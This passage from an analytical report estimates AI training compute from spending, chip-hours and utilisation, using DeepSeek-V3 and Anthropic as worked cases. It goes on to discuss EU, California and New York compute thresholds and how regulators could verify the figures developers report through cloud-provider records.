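An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30–45% utilisation of the 16-bit peak would have estimated 3.0 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the figure calculated from the model's size. But DeepSeek performed most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, and it achieved only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. The faster format sped up the multiplications, but the time spent on communication and other work did not shrink in proportion. An analyst who knew about the 8-bit training and assumed the usual one-third utilisation of the 8-bit peak would therefore have estimated 6.6 × 10^24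 FLOP, twice the right amount.

The DeepSeek case is good evidence for the last step of the chain but no evidence for the earlier ones, because DeepSeek published the chip-hours that outsiders usually have to infer from a bill, a price per chip-hour and a guess at the final run's share.

DeepSeek also published a cost of $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The company stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it didn't include salaries either. The $5.576 million is therefore a notional rent for one run and a poor guide to what the company spent, though many people took it for the price of developing the model.

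Buying the cluster of 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek trained on would have cost far more, $82 million at $40,000 per chip. The run occupied this cluster for about 57 days. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, renting all of DeepSeek's R&D compute would have cost $25–58 million.

Dividing $5.576 million by $2 per chip-hour gives the right number of chip-hours only because DeepSeek used the same rate to calculate the $5.576 million. Dividing by a market rent of $1.50 would give 3.7 million hours, a third too many. Anyone who mistook the $5.576 million for DeepSeek's total R&D spending and assigned a tenth of it to the final run would underestimate the training compute tenfold.

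### A full estimate from Anthropic's accounts

The same steps can turn Anthropic's $5.93 billion into an estimate for one large training run in the first half of 2026. The estimate isn't for a particular Claude model, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it divided the money among its models.

training compute = R&D spending × final run's share ÷ price per H100e-hour × 3,600 × 989 trillion × utilisation

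The 989 trillion is the H100's 16-bit peak. It also works for a mixed fleet measured in H100e, because the main chips Anthropic uses are all about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. The price ranges from $1.50 to $4 per H100e-hour, to cover both long contracts and expensive short-notice rentals. Utilisation ranges from 30% to 45%. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range.

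| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | $5.93 billion | $5.93 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Final run's share | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Cost of the run | $593 million | $1.19 billion | $2.37 billion |
| Price per H100e-hour | $4.00 | $2.45 | $1.50 |
| H100e-hours | 148 million | 484 million | 1.58 billion |
| Utilisation | 30% | 36.7% | 45% |
| Training compute | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |

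The final run's share applies to money, so the calculation uses it before converting money to chip-hours. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, but the utilisation range already describes a final run, so raising the share as well would count the same advantage twice.

The highest result is 16 times the lowest. The next table shows how much of that spread comes from each input when the other two stay at their middle values.

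| Input | Range | Training compute | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run's share | 10–40% | 3.2 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.0 |
| Price per H100e-hour | $4.00–1.50 | 3.9 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.7 |
| Utilisation | 30–45% | 5.2 × 10^26 to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 |

The final run's share causes the most uncertainty. Measuring utilisation perfectly would reduce the spread from 16-fold to about 11-fold, while knowing the share would reduce it to fourfold. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes together. If each range were a 90% interval and the errors were independent, the combined 90% interval would run from 2.6 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

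The size of Anthropic's fleet suggests that the company paid less than $4 per H100e-hour on average. At that price, its $8.95 billion would have covered only 515,000 H100e over the half-year, but Epoch AI estimates that it already had 1.19 million at the end of 2025. If the fleet had stayed that size, the average price would have been $1.73. Anthropic was adding chips, so the real average was probably lower.

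At $1.73 per H100e-hour, the middle estimate rises from 6.3 × 10^26 to 9.0 × 10^26 FLOP. At $1.21, the price that Anthropic's spending and power implied for the end of 2025, it rises to 1.3 × 10^27, and the top of the range rises to 3.1 × 10^27. On price alone, the low end of the table therefore looks less likely than the high end. But these prices are averages, and if the run used newly rented GPUs from SpaceX, which probably cost well over $3, the same money bought far fewer operations.

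Other considerations suggest a lower estimate. A 90-day run that used 40% of six months' R&D spending would occupy about 80% of the R&D chips, leaving little for experiments or for Anthropic's own use of Claude. A 20% share would occupy about 40% of them, which is more plausible. Utilisation may also be lower than the table assumes. If a third of the run's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% of peak speed and the rest ran at 36.7%, the average would be 28%, and the middle estimate would fall by about a quarter.

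Given these points, a large run on this budget most plausibly used between 3 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. More detailed accounts of Anthropic's spending would narrow that range only slightly unless they separated the final run from the rest of R&D. If Anthropic published the run's chip-hours, as DeepSeek did, the calculation would no longer need the share or the price, and only the 1.5-fold uncertainty from utilisation would remain.

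## How accurate the estimates are, and what they can decide

The estimate for Anthropic's large run spans a factor of five, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic hasn't published the run's compute. A few developers have published a cost, a bill or a number of chip-hours, which lets outsiders check some of the steps behind such an estimate.

### Tests against known values

Cottier and colleagues looked for models whose developers had reported both the hardware used and the cost, and found two, BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B. They estimated the cost of each in two ways. The rental method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud rental price. The amortised method adds the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the run.

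Meta's training log for OPT-175B lists 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million, about 25% too low, and the amortised method gave $700,000, 65% too low. Cottier and colleagues suggest that the cluster cost more per hour than its number of GPUs implies, or that the hourly rate in the log was approximate.

BLOOM's true cost is less certain. Its developers had a €3 million grant, which also paid for experiments and smaller models. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, and if it used the same share of the grant, it cost about $1.2 million. The rental method gave $1.99 million, two-thirds above that estimate, and the amortised method gave $0.8–0.9 million, 25–33% below it. The rental method may have overshot because BLOOM's developers used a French public supercomputer, where no cloud company was taking a profit.

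Both tests start from a known number of chip-hours, so they check only the estimated cost per chip-hour. An analyst with a bill would divide it by that cost to estimate the chip-hours. For OPT-175B's $1.98 million, the rental method's price would give about a third too many chip-hours, and the amortised cost would give 2.8 times the true number. For BLOOM, the rental price would give 40% too few, and the amortised cost 33–50% too many.

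Press reports had put Anthropic's 2025 spending on cloud computing at $6.8 billion. The company's prospectus later gave $7.33 billion for compute, so the reports were 7% too low. That error was within the margin of about 20% in either direction that Epoch AI had allowed for.

The filing also tests the growth curve that Epoch AI used to estimate Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times, which leaves $5.0 billion for the second half. If spending grew exponentially at a steady rate, it rose 4.6-fold during the year from a starting rate of $3.1 billion a year. Epoch AI's central case had 3.2-fold growth and a starting rate of $3.6 billion, about 15% too high. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, a price that remains untested, the lower starting rate would reduce the estimate from 209,000 H100e to about 182,000,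 still well inside the published interval.

A third kind of test compares two ways of counting FLOP, one from the hardware and one from the model's size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU, reports that the two counts are close when developers disclose all the inputs and differ by at most a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of them. The simple rule of six FLOP per parameter per token also works well. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed count that includes the compute for processing long texts.

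The next table adds two cases from earlier steps in the chain, Google's contract with SpaceX and DeepSeek-V3.

| Step tested | Known value | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the bill | Anthropic's 2025 compute spending | 7% too low |
| Run rate from yearly bills | Anthropic's half-year spending | About 15% too high |
| Cost per chip-hour | OPT-175B and BLOOM | Rental method: 25% too low and 66% too high. Amortised method: 65% and 25–33% too low |
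| Bill to number of chips | Google's contract with SpaceX | About three times too many chips at 2025 prices |
| Chip-hours to FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | Close when using the 16-bit peak, twice too high when using the 8-bit peak |
| Fleet to a single run | None published | Unknown |

The last row is the most worrying, because the final run's share of the fleet is also the largest source of uncertainty in the Anthropic estimate. Nobody has published a test of the whole calculation, from a frontier developer's bill to the number of operations used to train a named model.

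### How errors combine

Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval for each type of cost estimate.

| Estimate | True cost as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Buying the hardware, GPUs | 0.5 to 2 |
| Buying the hardware, TPUs | 0.2 to 4 |
| Amortised cost of the run, GPUs | 0.3 to 4 |
| Amortised cost of the run, TPUs | 0.2 to 5 |

The intervals come from drawing thousands of random combinations of inputs, each from a plausible range, and recording how widely the results varied. For instance, the ratio of server price to chip price ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, around a default of 1.64. The intervals are therefore only as good as the judgements behind those ranges. OPT-175B's true cost was 2.8 times the amortised estimate and BLOOM's was 1.3 to 1.5 times, so both fall inside the 0.3–4 range. This is weak support, because intervals that contain the true cost only half the time would still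 contain it in both cases one time in four.

Because the chain is a product, its errors combine by multiplication. If the errors are independent, and input *i* could be wrong by a factor of *f*ᵢ in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor *F*, where

(ln *F*)² = (ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + (ln *f*₃)² + …

If three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the result could be wrong by a factor of 2.0. The factor is not 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) because independent errors are seldom all in the same direction.

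Squaring the errors also means that the most uncertain input dominates. If one input could be wrong by a factor of 2 and two others by a factor of 1.3, the combined factor is 2.2. Eliminating both smaller errors would only reduce it to 2.0. When estimating a single run, an analyst gains little from refining the estimate of a GB200's power consumption while the final run's share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

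The formula fails when one mistake affects several inputs. In the three-input example, the factor would be 3.4 if a single wrong assumption pushed all three inputs in the same direction. An analyst who treated the errors as independent would report 2.0 and be overconfident.

Epoch AI accounts for this problem when it links the errors in Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 bills, with a correlation of 0.5. This is sensible because reporters who defined "cloud computing" too broadly in one year probably did so in the next. But in its 2025 model, Epoch AI varies Anthropic's total power and the share used by Trainium2 chips independently, even though it inferred that share partly from the size of one Amazon campus. The campus is the same size whatever the total, so if Anthropic's total power was higher than 1.4 gigawatts, the Trainium2 share was smaller.

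If Trainium2 chips used 718 megawatts regardless of total power, varying the total from 0.99 to 1.89 gigawatts would give a range of 807,000 to 1.69 million H100e. If they instead used a fixed 52% of the total, the range would be about 850,000 to 1.63 million. Ignoring the link between total power and Trainium2's share of it therefore makes the range only slightly too narrow here. An error in the price matters more because it affects the estimates for every developer that rents, so it doesn't average out when several developers' fleets are added together.

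### Why growth rates are more reliable

An estimate that is off by the same factor every year still gives the right growth rate. If an analyst always counts half the true number of chips, the estimated fleet still doubles whenever the real one does.

In Cottier and colleagues' data, the rental method gave costs about twice as high, on average, as the amortised method. But costs grew at similar rates under both, 2.5-fold a year with the rental method (90% interval 2.1 to 3.1) and 2.4-fold with the amortised method (2.0 to 2.9), and the difference was not statistically significant. Changing the assumed rate of depreciation hardly affected the growth rate.

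Errors that change over time do not cancel out of growth rates, and they distort those rates most over short periods. If an estimate drifts from correct to twice the true value over eight years, the drift inflates the yearly growth factor by only 9%. The same drift within one year doubles the growth factor. This is why the spending and power methods could disagree so much about OpenAI's growth during 2025, even though they agreed about its size at the end of that year.

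Small errors in a growth rate also become large errors in a forecast. Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their interval for the growth rate implies a cost between about $560 million and $2.3 billion. Forecasts of how many models will cross a legal threshold are even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

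### Thresholds counted in operations

The EU treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

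Developers may use any estimation method. The guidelines describe two: the hardware method (chips × time × peak speed × utilisation) and the architecture method (operations calculated from the size of the model and its training data). With the hardware method, if the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the run uses several types of chip, the peak speed is an average weighted by the number of each type. All operations count equally regardless of precision, including 8-bit operations.

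| A developer must count | A developer may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Model evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that it merges into the model or starts from | Training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from |
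| Any other computing that directly updates the model's parameters | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

An outsider who counts chips will have trouble with the right-hand column, because the same cluster may do both kinds of work. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of six, so a count of everything the chips did would be a third higher than the legal figure.

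The European Commission leaves developers to judge whether their estimates fall within its 30% margin, but expects them to document their assumptions. With that margin, a reported figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could correspond to a true value of 1.17 × 10^25, just over it. For any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

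California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The strictest duties fall on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

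The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions almost word for word. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither state's definition specifies an estimation method or an error margin, or mentions synthetic data, so two careful developers could report different totals for identical runs.

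Including later changes makes an outsider's work easier in one respect, because if a base model is above 10^26, every version built on it is too, however little computing the update took.

### Thresholds counted in dollars

Some bills have set a threshold partly in dollars. The best known is SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes its main test as both more than 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million. The developer would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. New York's original RAISE Act (New York State Senate) combined the same two numbers and required "published" market prices.

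Pricing every run at cloud rates would have treated companies that own chips and companies that rent them alike, so a company could not have escaped the law by owning old chips with almost no book value. But the result would have depended heavily on which price the developer chose.

At 40% of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. That costs $70 million at $1 an hour, $100 million at $1.42 and $280 million at $4. At 30% utilisation, the run takes 94 million hours and costs $100 million at $1.07 an hour.

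| Price per H100-hour | Where the price comes from | Cost at 40% utilisation | Cost at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Illustration | $70 million | $94 million |
| $1.30 | Three-year contracts, August 2025 | $91 million | $122 million |
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | $119 million | $159 million |
| $2.84 | Composite index, October 2025 | $199 million | $266 million |
| $4.00 | Illustration | $281 million | $374 million |

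The three middle prices come from SemiAnalysis and are dated within about two months of one another. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations would have been exempt at the three-year price but covered at the other two. New York's reference to published prices would have narrowed the choice of price, but posted prices are often much higher than the rents large developers pay.

The amount of computing that a dollar threshold allows also changes with market prices. Computing per dollar of chips has grown about 1.38-fold a year, and at that pace $100 million buys five times as many operations after five years. The dollar test would have kept exempting smaller developers as training became cheaper, while a threshold fixed in operations covers more of them over time. When rents rise, as they did in 2026, the dollar test exempts fewer runs.

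New York replaced its law's spending tests with the $500 million revenue test before the law took effect. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Outsiders can check revenue far more easily than spending on computing, at least for companies that publish accounts, but revenue doesn't measure the size of a model.

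California may revise its definitions again. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Among other things, the department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

### Who can tell which side of the line a model is on

An outsider, a cloud company and a developer can each answer a different version of the question of whether training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how close to that threshold an estimate has to be before each of them can no longer tell whether the true figure is above or below it.

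| Evidence | Possible error | Estimates that leave the answer open |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own records, within the EU's margin | 30% | 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Known chip-hours for one run, utilisation between 20% and 60% | A factor of 1.7 | 5.8 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| R&D spending, as in the Anthropic estimate | A factor of 2.4 | 4.2 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The 20–60% range for utilisation comes from Erben and colleagues. The bottom row also assumes that the outsider knows the R&D spending exactly.

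That row can be converted into dollars using the ranges for price, share and utilisation from the Anthropic estimate. If a developer spends more than about $2.3 billion on R&D compute in half a year, its largest run almost certainly exceeds 10^26 FLOP. If it spends less than about $400 million, the run almost certainly doesn't. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the amounts are $230 million and $40 million.

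Anthropic's $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 is far above the upper mark, so an outsider can be confident that the company is a frontier developer under California's law. MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $95 million per half-year. That makes a run above 10^26 very unlikely but doesn't settle whether one exceeded the EU threshold. The ranges are less reliable for a company like MiniMax, though, because they come mainly from evidence about much larger laboratories.

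An outsider can't extend the conclusion about Anthropic to a named model. Spending of $5.93 billion is enough for a run above the threshold, but it doesn't show which Claude model came from that run or whether a smaller Claude model is also above the threshold. This matters because some duties apply to each model. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model.

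A developer can answer these questions from its own records, often before training starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has a firm figure in the last weeks before the run, once it has fixed the model's design and reserved the chips. By then it knows the number and type of chips, the planned duration and the utilisation it achieved in smaller experiments. An outsider usually has to wait months for the bill, and by then the developer may already have released the model.

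Even a developer's records have gaps. Usage logs can't separate two programs running on the same GPU at the same time, so if a chip trains one model while serving another, the logs can't show how much of its compute went to training. Frequent hardware failures also make it unwieldy to keep a separate log for every chip in a very large cluster. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept totals and averages instead.

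### What cloud companies could report

Cloud companies could give regulators evidence that doesn't come from the developer. They already record which customer uses which chips, and for how long, for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues discuss proposals to use these records to check the compute that a developer declares and to find undeclared runs.

For a declared run, the cloud company would tell the regulator what kind of work the customer appeared to be doing and how much compute the customer had available. Tens of thousands of accelerators joined by a fast network and busy for weeks would suggest a large training run. Measuring the data traffic between the accelerators could help identify the work more precisely.

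To find undeclared runs, cloud companies would verify the identity of any customer with access to a large amount of computing power, as banks do to prevent money laundering. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. It also required companies to report clusters with a peak of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

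The cloud company's records can rule out a training run above 10^26 operations more easily than they can prove one. A customer that rents 13,000 H100s for 90 days has 28 million chip-hours. Those chips could barely reach 10^26 operations even at 100% of their 16-bit peak, so the customer is below the threshold at any realistic utilisation. A customer with 50,000 H100s for the same period could have performed 7.7 × 10^25 operations at 20% utilisation or 2.3 × 10^26 at 60%. The bill alone doesn't show the utilisation, or whether the customer trained one model or ten.

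This kind of upper limit is useless for the largest developers, because they are already known to be capable of training a frontier model. Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100e could perform 1.9 × 10^28 operations in half a year at their 16-bit peak, almost 200 times the threshold. The records would be most useful for customers that a regulator had never heard of, or for checking the chip-hours that a known developer had declared for a particular run.

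Cloud companies may object that reporting would expose their customers' secrets. A record of when a rival started a large run, and on how many chips, is commercially valuable. Erben and colleagues point out that hardware figures reveal less than the information needed to check a count based on model size. That check requires the model's design and the amount of training data, which developers guard more closely. Aggregated hardware totals would reveal less still. This is a good reason to choose hardware records over design documents, but the records would still need to be kept confidential.

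Evasion is harder to address. A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole, or train on its own chips. Splitting a run isn't a sign of bad intent, since Anthropic already uses several suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons. To measure a split run, a regulator would have to combine reports from many companies under a common customer identity. When the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google, the cloud company's records aren't independent evidence.

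Erben and colleagues suggest other checks that don't depend on one supplier's records:

- Developers would report both a hardware count and a count from model size. A tenfold gap would be evidence of false reporting. A twofold gap would not, because honest estimates can differ by that much.
- Regulators could compare the declared chip-hours with the electricity used. If each H100 and its share of the other equipment draws up to 1,453 watts, 70 million H100-hours take at most about 102 gigawatt-hours, before cooling.
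- A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would prompt an investigation, although better algorithms could also explain the result.
- Employees could report violations through protected channels.

These checks would make a large lie difficult, because a developer would have to falsify several records consistently, but they would do little to prevent a small one. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25, and still be within the twofold gap that a regulator has to tolerate.

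About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so compulsory reporting to the EU would require cooperation from other governments or the enforcement of EU law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to prove that it has complied. Those records could settle an honest dispute about a model near the threshold, but a developer that had hidden a run would have no reason to request them.
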